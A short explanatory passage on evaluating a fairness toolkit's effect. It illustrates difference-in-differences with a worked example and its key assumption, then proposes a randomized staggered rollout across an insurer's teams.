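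When a company can't assign toolkits at random, researchers can compare changes over time in groups that do and don't adopt one. Suppose the share of products with serious problems falls from 40% to 25% in a division that adopts a toolkit, and from 38% to 33% in a division that doesn't. The share fell by 15 percentage points in the first division and 5 in the second, so the toolkit's estimated effect is a 10-point reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both divisions would have changed by the same amount without the toolkit. It would give the wrong answer if the first division had also hired a team of fairness experts that year.

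Introducing the toolkit gradually would be more reliable, and every team would eventually get it. The insurer probably can't train all its teams in the same month, so it could draw lots for the order and compare teams that have the toolkit with those still waiting. It would have to start measuring before the first training day, and teams that volunteered to go first would have to accept the order drawn.
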